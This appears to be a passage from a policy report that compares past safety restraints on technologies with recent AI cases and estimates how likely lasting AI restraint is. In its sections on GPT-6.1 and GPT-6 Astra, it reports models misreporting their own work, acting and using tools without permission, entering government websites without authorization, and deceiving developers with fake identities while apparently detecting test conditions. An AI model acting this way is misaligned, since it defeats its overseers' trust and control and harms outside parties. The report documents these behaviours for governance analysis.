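
Causes also tend to occur together. By 1987 the ozone hole had caused alarm, substitutes for CFCs seemed likely, few companies made CFCs, and profits were thin. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political pressure, science and economic incentives were all necessary for the treaty, but one case can't show whether each one was. Participants' accounts don't settle such questions either. Andersen and colleagues, some of whom worked on the treaty, suggest that a 1975 study of the ozone layer helped end American plans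 for supersonic fleets, but Congress had stopped funding the plane in 1971.

Maas's proposed causes are hard to generalize for a similar reason. He thinks unilateral restraint was easier when a technology took many steps to build, made no money during development and belonged to a single institution. That fits the government projects that make up much of his list, but not German reactors, GM crops or Bendectin, which were already in commercial use.

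Comparing the same technology in two places avoids some of these problems, because its hazards and possible substitutes are much the same in both:

| Technology | Went ahead | Held back | A likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrial donation | Britain | United States | Parliament voted on the safety evidence, while Congress kept the FDA from considering it |
| Insect-resistant eggplant | Bangladesh | India | An Indian minister overrode the regulator |
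| Morning sickness drug | Canada | United States | Far more lawsuits in the United States |
| Nuclear power | France | Italy | Italians voted on it directly |
| COVID-19 challenge trial | Britain | United States | The British government commissioned the trial itself |

In most of these pairs, the countries differed in who had the power to stop the technology and what that person or group would lose by doing so. This suggests that chokepoints and lopsided incentives explain restraint better than the properties of the technology do. The evidence is limited because the countries also differed in other ways, and the pairs stand out because their outcomes differed. Countries can't be compared this way when a restraint covers the whole world, like the one on CFCs.

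## Applying the same tests to AI systems held back so far

Governments, courts and customers imposed most of the restraints counted so far. AI developers have more often held back their own systems, so the main evidence about their motives is their own statements. A company that withholds a model for safety may also lack the chips to run it, want to protect another product, or want publicity. What the company gave up and what its rivals were selling at the time are usually better evidence of its motives than its announcement.

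Withholding an AI model from the public removes less of the danger than withholding an airliner or a crop, because the company can still use the model internally, where the model may be able to reach outside computers over the internet.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a program that could write realistic paragraphs. It released only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), and kept back the full one, with 1.5 billion. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society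 adapt.

OpenAI released a larger version in May, another in August and the full model in November, and reported minimal evidence of misuse. When it published the August version, it warned that malicious use could still change its plans, so the schedule depended, at least officially, on evidence.

OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a full staged release. Two graduate students had also reproduced the full model in August, using about $50,000 of cloud computing.

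Safety was probably the main reason OpenAI held back GPT-2, because a publicity stunt would not have needed nine months of studying misuse. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers dismissed the decision as a stunt. The attention was useful to a laboratory that needed investors, and OpenAI gave up little because it had no product to sell. The restraint applied more to publishing research than to deployment, since nobody had yet built a business on GPT-2.

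Staged release works only if the developer keeps control of the weights, the file of learned numbers that lets anyone with enough computing power run the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked in 2022, 12 days after the company first offered the model as an online service.

### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

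Google announced a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and said it would not release a public demonstration, because of problems with safety and bias. It showed a successor, LaMDA, at its developer conference in May 2021, and in August 2022 it let small groups of Americans try a limited version. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, a little over three years after announcing Meena.

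The risks were real, as chatbots of that period often invented facts and could produce abusive replies. Two of the engineers behind Google's chatbots, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 after failing to persuade the company to release one. Their startup, Character.AI, opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, and parents later sued it over the deaths of teenage users.

Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Its search business brought in $162 billion in 2022, mostly from advertisements, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have led people to see fewer of them. Each answer also cost more to compute than a page of search results. After ChatGPT came out, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told employees that the company faced more "reputational risk" than a startup. In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard, contained a mistake about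 a telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

Google released Bard within four months of ChatGPT's release, without having solved the problems it had cited in 2020. The safety risk had hardly changed, but waiting had become much worse for Google's business. Safety was therefore a substantial reason for the delay, but it was enough to hold the product back only while no rival was selling something similar. Fear of embarrassment counts only partly as a safety concern, because a wrong answer about a telescope harms only the company.

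### Selling face recognition to police

Over four days in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies held back face recognition. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon stopped police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year and said it hoped Congress would use the time to write rules. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law regulated it.

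Facial recognition worked well enough for police to use, but unevenly. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that many of them wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, although the most accurate showed little difference. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man, Robert Williams, after a false match. Wrongful arrest harms bystanders, so that part of the objection concerns safety, but opposition to mass surveillance would remain even if the software never made a mistake.

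The timing suggests that publicity mattered too. None of the three gave up much revenue, since Amazon had few known police customers and Microsoft said it had none in the United States. But Amazon's decision to extend its halt indefinitely in May 2021, when far fewer people were paying attention, is better evidence of sincere concern.

The companies' halts have lasted more than six years but have done little to prevent wide use of facial recognition by police, because Clearview AI, NEC, Idemia and others kept selling it. Some governments also restricted its use by their own police, starting with San Francisco in 2019, but New Orleans and Virginia loosened their rules in 2022.

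### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, won permission in August 2023 to sell driverless taxi rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise stopped driverless rides across the country two days later. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 fine.

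GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, not safety. Because of the crash, Cruise had lost its permits, its chief executive and a year of progress, so safety was a substantial cause. But Cruise had also lost roughly $3.5 billion in 2023, and GM might have stopped funding it anyway. The closure is weak evidence about driverless cars in general, because California stopped only Cruise. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept its permits in the same city and kept growing.

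Waymo later faced a narrower restriction when California barred its driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no crashes or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets as of November 18, Fortune reported.

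Waymo reports that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. If that is right, keeping the cars off the road would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. But Waymo chose the comparison, and an average over all its driving can't show how well the cars handle a closed freeway lane. By November 30 the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops.

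Safety is clearly the main reason for the freeway order, because Waymo had a commercial interest in continuing and the state gained nothing by stopping the company. But the restraint is very small, since it covers one kind of road and was less than a month old in early December. Passengers can take the same trip with a human driver.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release it to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. That month it became the first model to break through the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen large companies and some 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

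A shortage of computing power is another plausible explanation for the limited access. Anthropic charged those customers $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words), five times the price of its best public model, which suggests that Mythos was expensive to run. If Anthropic lacked the chips to serve everyone, it would have had to limit access anyway. But a shortage doesn't explain why it chose organizations that look after critical software instead of the customers who would pay most. Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. As with GPT-2, calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises it, and this time the company had expensive products to sell.

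Safety was probably the main reason Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but rivals caught up within months. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September, and on December 1 the UK institute reported that it had broken into the institute's hardest test network in every completed run. The institute switched off the model's safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers get less help with hacking than this result suggests. Anthropic's own staff used Mythos Preview throughout, so the restriction did not protect anyone from mistakes the model might make inside the company.

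Governments can also withdraw models that companies are already selling. According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. The withdrawal counts as a pause, and was much shorter than most pauses in other fields.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission,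 sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

Feasibility is harder to judge here than for a nuclear plant, because a model that misreports its own work is both more dangerous and less useful. OpenAI might have held the model back as defective even if nobody had worried about harm. But the company had just seen its AI agents cause harm. According to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, it had disclosed that the agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorization, and it had paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

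The decision was commercially awkward because it came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and because some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected people to call it a bid for investors' attention, but noted that investors were already reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI may also have wanted to look responsible, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. That could explain the timing of the announcement better than the decision itself, which meant giving up a product.

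A stronger reason for doubt is that OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra. On the day of the announcement, the UK institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. These attacks included creating fake identities to deceive developers and putting malicious code into open-source software. The institute noted that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. OpenAI therefore applied a stricter standard to launching a model than to withdrawing one, perhaps because customers complain more about losing something they already use.

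OpenAI's safety concern very likely caused the cancellation, but customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned and could buy comparable models from Anthropic in the meantime. Jackson reports that OpenAI kept the same base model for later versions. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### Anthropic's November announcement

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several restraints at once. They are easy to confuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported a six-week delay to a model's release, but in the passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes from the essay, the six weeks apply to training:

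| Measure | What it holds back | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on general release of new frontier models | Deployment | Until misuse classifiers improve |
| Limited use of one frontier model by staff | Internal use | Not stated |
| Delay in pretraining the next model | Development | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones | Internal use | 14 days, as an experiment |

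Misuse classifiers are programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse, such as a cyberattack. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Of the measures, only the pause on general release counts as restraint on deployment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out the measures alongside proposals for new laws and described the measures as first steps toward following the same principles voluntarily.

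Six weeks is much less of a delay than it sounds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the pause in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is roughly

2.5 / 42 ≈ 6 percent

of the delay. Other research continues during the pause, and the company can build what it learns into the delayed model. The group thinks its figure is slightly too low.

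The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic applied it to every new model. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate is not independent confirmation. They explain that researchers would lose little during each wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

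These estimates measure how much the restraints slow AI down, but Amodei said the pretraining delay was primarily meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model follows human intentions and values. A six-week delay could help with security even if it hardly changes when dangerous systems arrive, though outsiders can't yet tell whether this one helped.

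Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay, but publicity and commercial interest are other possible explanations. The company had gone public on November 19 in a record offering that raised $81 billion. Its shares closed up 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors evidently did not expect the delay to cost much, though the jump may have had other causes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumors that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic also had good reason to want to look careful. Nolan notes that safety researchers had recently broken with the company and that more than 100 protesters had gathered at its headquarters on the day of the listing.

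The delay might also be an ordinary gap between training runs. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using its chips for the later stages of training. Another replied that a whistleblower might expose such a trick. Only the company's records of its chip use could settle this.

Other sacrifices are harder to explain as publicity. Amodei said Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Pausing the release of new models also means losing sales while rivals keep selling theirs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that the company sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not, or circumstances leave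 it no choice. Safety was probably the main reason for the release pause. The case is weaker for the pretraining delay, since the delay may have been only a small sacrifice.

### How the AI cases score

The table applies the report's two readings to the cases in which a company or government held back deployment:

| Case | Was safety the main reason? | Duration | Similar product from others | Reading it passes |
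|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Probably | Nine months | Within six months | Loose |
| Google's chatbots | Partly | About three years | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Loose |
| Face recognition for police | Partly | 2020 to now | On sale throughout | Loose |
| Cruise | Partly | 2023 until it closed in 2024 | Waymo, throughout | Loose |
| Waymo on California freeways | Yes | Since November 2026 | Taxis with drivers | Loose |
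| Claude Mythos Preview | Probably | Months, from April 2026 | By September 2026 | Loose |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Very likely | Weeks | On sale throughout | Loose |
| Anthropic's release pause | Probably | Weeks so far, no end date | On sale throughout | Loose |

None of the eight AI cases could pass the strict reading, which requires at least ten years of restraint, because the oldest began in 2019. Adding them to the 30 earlier cases would lower the share that passes from 23 percent to 18 percent, but only because AI restraint is so recent.

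Most of these cases would not meet the strict reading just by lasting longer, because it requires restraint across at least one country and these companies could hold back only their own products. Amazon's halt will reach ten years in 2030 if it continues, but police will still have other suppliers. California's freeway order applies to every Waymo car in the state, but not to those in other states.

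## Judging what the history predicts for AI

The AI restraints are so recent that any forecast of how long one could last has to rely on older technologies. Of the 30 earlier cases, 23 percent pass the strict reading. That share is a sensible starting point for AI only if AI resembles those technologies in the ways that helped or hindered restraint.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works usually base the comparison on the size of the possible harm and the mix of civilian and military uses. They also note that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, and that governments do not agree on its dangers as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz concludes that the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows which policies would fail for AI. That makes nuclear history worth studying,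 but it gives no reason to expect that AI will be held back as often as nuclear technology was.

### Features that help or hinder restraint

| Feature of AI | Effect on restraint | Nearest past case |
|---|---|---|
| Few chip makers, and training in large data centers | Helps | A few suppliers cut off implant makers |
| Software that copies freely | Hinders | Farmers can replant saved seed, but it spreads slowly |
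| Quick private profit | Hinders | German reactors closed despite large profits |
| Rivalry between states | Hinders, mostly worldwide | GM crops spread abroad during Europe's halt |
| No full substitute | Hinders | CFCs had substitutes, and nearly every country gave them up |
| Use inside the company | Makes holding back a release cheaper, but less protective | None |

AI developers need advanced chips, much as reactors need uranium. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Hidden chips would be harder for inspectors to find than hidden uranium, because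 chips are not radioactive.

Chips are a much weaker chokepoint once training is over. A few chips can run the finished model, and the weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a company has deleted every copy. Germany could close its reactors after decades of use, but a government might not be able to withdraw a dangerous model that thousands of people had downloaded.

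AI companies have more reason to fight restrictions than the chemical companies that earned almost nothing from implants, because AI can bring quick profit. That profit may still not persuade governments. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that politicians hear grand economic promises about many technologies and can't easily tell which to believe.

Substitutes make short restraints easier to sustain than long ones. An older model can do most of the work of a slightly better one, so customers lose little if a company holds back one release. If every developer had to stop at today's level for ten years, the gap between the models people had and the ones they could have had would keep growing, and so would the pressure to end the restraint.

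### Restraint on release and restraint on development

Rules about release don't apply to the models a company uses for its own research. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, mention a report suggesting that AI has dramatically sped up Anthropic's development of AI, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. A ban on release would reduce these companies' sales, which help pay for training, but would not stop them from building better models.

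The 30 cases can't provide a base rate for halts on development, because a technology that people stopped before it worked doesn't count as feasible under the strict reading. Restraints on research in those cases lasted from seven months, for recombinant DNA, to almost thirty years, for human cloning, and some had more to do with morality than safety.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting AI development while still letting people use existing AI. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and officials would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The upper limit is strict, since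 training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The proposal would also restrict research into better training methods, because these let developers build a stronger model with the same number of operations.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a developer has a model clearly more capable than any on sale in December 2026. What is the chance that safety concerns will keep models like it out of wide use in the United States for at least ten years?

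It is easiest to adjust a base rate by working with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Seven of the 30 cases passed the strict reading, so the starting odds are 7/23, or about 0.30. Each feature of AI then multiplies the odds by a factor. In principle, the factor is how common that feature is among technologies that people held back, divided by how common it is among those that went ahead. Nobody has measured these factors, so the ones here are assumptions:

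| Feature | Assumed factor |
|---|---|
| Few chip makers and large data centers | 2 |
| Software that copies freely | 1/2 |
| Quick private profit | 1/2 |
| Rivalry between states | 1/2 |
| No full substitute | 1/2 |
| Use inside the company | 1 |

Together they multiply the odds by 1/8:

0.30 × 1/8 ≈ 0.038

which is a probability of about 4 percent.

Multiplying all the factors probably exaggerates the difference, because profit, rivalry and the lack of a substitute partly reflect the same fact, that AI is very valuable. One way to correct for this is to raise the combined factor to a power *w* between 0 and 1:

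new odds = starting odds × (1/8)ʷ

The differences have no effect when *w* is 0 and full weight when *w* is 1. When *w* is one half, the factor is about 0.35 and the probability is 10 percent. The table repeats the calculation for the three ways of counting the historical cases. In its last column, every feature has full weight, but chip concentration is assumed to multiply the odds by 8 instead of 2.

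| Way of counting past cases | Differences ignored | Half weight | Full weight | Full weight, chips × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each technology once | 14% | 6% | 2% | 8% |
| The 30 cases | 23% | 10% | 4% | 13% |
| Each EU country separately | 57% | 32% | 14% | 40% |

The results range from 2 to 57 percent, so the history alone does not settle the question. The bottom row is the least useful for a forecast about one country because it counts what was largely one European dispute 25 times. In the other two rows, every result that accounts for the differences is below the base rate. A result above it would require assuming that the concentration of chips multiplies the odds by more than 16.

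The factor for rivalry may lower the estimate too much, because competition from abroad rarely ended a restraint within one country. Removing the factor raises the estimate from 4 percent to 7 percent. A serious accident would also change the odds, as Chernobyl and Fukushima did for nuclear power.

Worldwide restraint is much less likely. Among the 21 technologies in the 30 cases, only GM wheat stayed out of every country for ten years mainly because of safety concerns. Applying the same factors at full weight to this 1 in 21 rate gives a probability of about 0.6 percent.

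### Could a long pause hold?

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 online debate about pausing AI in which the participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause meant. They largely agreed that a successful pause would ban models above a certain size, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, and leave smaller models alone or regulate them.

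Heninger thinks ordinary regulation could stop AI for a long time, as he believes it did with nuclear power. He imagines that someone told in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might expect a war or an economic collapse, but neither happened. Heninger admits that the dates are not quite fair, since one plant begun in 1973 opened in 2016. The example is also weak evidence that regulation alone can stop an industry, because safety rules were only one cause of nuclear power's rising costs.

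Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, also considered a long stop plausible, putting the chance at 10 to 50 percent that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Barnett argued that a short pause might turn into a long one because developers would have no way to prove a new model safe. Germany's three-month halt on nuclear power in 2011 was extended in a similar way. *The future of AI is already written*, which Barnett later co-wrote, calls such AI inevitable but allows for delays.

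Barnett thinks that enforcing a pause on AI for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, because training keeps getting cheaper. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, progress would cancel the increase in about a decade. Better algorithms cut costs even faster, and they often come from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping them would mean policing what researchers write. Any country that broke the agreement could become very rich. Barnett compares this to tax havens, which governments have failed to eliminate although the gains from being one are much smaller.

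Heninger replies that a long pause would itself slow algorithmic progress, because money and talented people would move to other fields, and that American law already applies to people who move abroad. This is a good answer for a pause of a few decades, though chips would keep improving for other purposes, such as video games. For much longer pauses, he doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary rules, since either would need the support of each new generation.

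Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that a global pause is unlikely and that enforcing one would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. A pause in only some countries would push research into places with looser rules. It would also leave safety researchers testing their ideas on weak models while chips improved. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, so ten years of pause would allow

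2^(10/2.5) = 16

times as much computing for the same money, and AI could improve suddenly when the pause ended. The NIH avoided an abrupt restart of recombinant DNA research by loosening its rules in steps, but Belrose doubts that governments would manage this well with AI.

Research continued elsewhere during most of the national restraints in the 30 cases, which supports Belrose's worry about a partial pause. Scher and colleagues, who favor a halt, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. There is now less support for Belrose's argument about safety research, which relied on GPT-4 being easy to align. In 2026, OpenAI canceled a much more capable model partly because it was not always honest with users.

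Peter Barnett agrees that falling costs could make restraint impossible, but concludes that governments should prepare early. He lists fifteen developments that would weaken their ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He thinks governments could still overcome company lobbying or a rival's refusal to allow inspections, but that undoing progress in algorithms or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible. Since nobody will know in advance when it will be too late, he recommends tracking chips now, keeping their production concentrated, and developing ways to tell whether a data center is training a model or just running one. He does not estimate how likely any of the fifteen developments is, but preparing would be a fairly small burden on governments, and they could still decide later not to restrain AI.

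A government that could enforce a pause might still not want one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines this with a game between two countries that each either race to build superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but if the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both countries. The authors took this figure from surveys of experts. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. *C* is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. For two equally capable countries, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the authors consider, their formulas give

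pause if the rival pauses: C ≥ (1/0.15) × (1 − e^(−1.5)) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6

pause even if the rival races: C ≥ (0.85/0.15) × (e^(1.5) − 1) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 8.9

If a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, both countries race. If it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does. In between, each prefers to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

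The model is a good counterargument to the claim that racing is always in a country's interest. It is weaker evidence that a pause would happen, because it assumes that pausing removes all risk and leaves out the problem of checking whether a rival has paused. Inspections would matter most in the middle range.

Safety concerns may slow AI deployment even without a pause. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organizations adopt AI slowly where mistakes could cause serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's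 own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to base its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

This argument is strong for hospitals and cars, but much weaker for writing software or doing AI research, where a company can test a model privately and fix its mistakes cheaply. Some of the delay in adoption also comes from organizations needing time to change how they work, rather than from safety concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions on AI and would rather make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse.

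### Bills before the US Congress

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

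Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and his co-authors say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. The government already temporarily withdrew Anthropic's best models in June, so the bill would change the legal basis for such restraint more than the practice.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original version, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have required audits and incident reports under uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In November, Representative Lori Trahan published a revision that lets states go further and also covers the risk from AI that builds better AI.

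The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to restraining development. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, for example if an AI agent broke into a stranger's computer. Developers can retrain their models, so liability might push them toward safer ones, as it seems to with medical devices. But if insurers could not estimate the possible damages, liability might drive smaller developers out of the market.

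Irwin (2026) reports in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would make it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it is now. California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories, which would matter nationally because many of the leading companies are there.

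Congress has moved slowly on AI. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had no timetable for voting on Senator John Kennedy's kill switch bill, the Sanders ban or a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). All of these bills, like the one on supersonic flight, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if the next Congress passed it in its first month, they would not apply until about July 2028.
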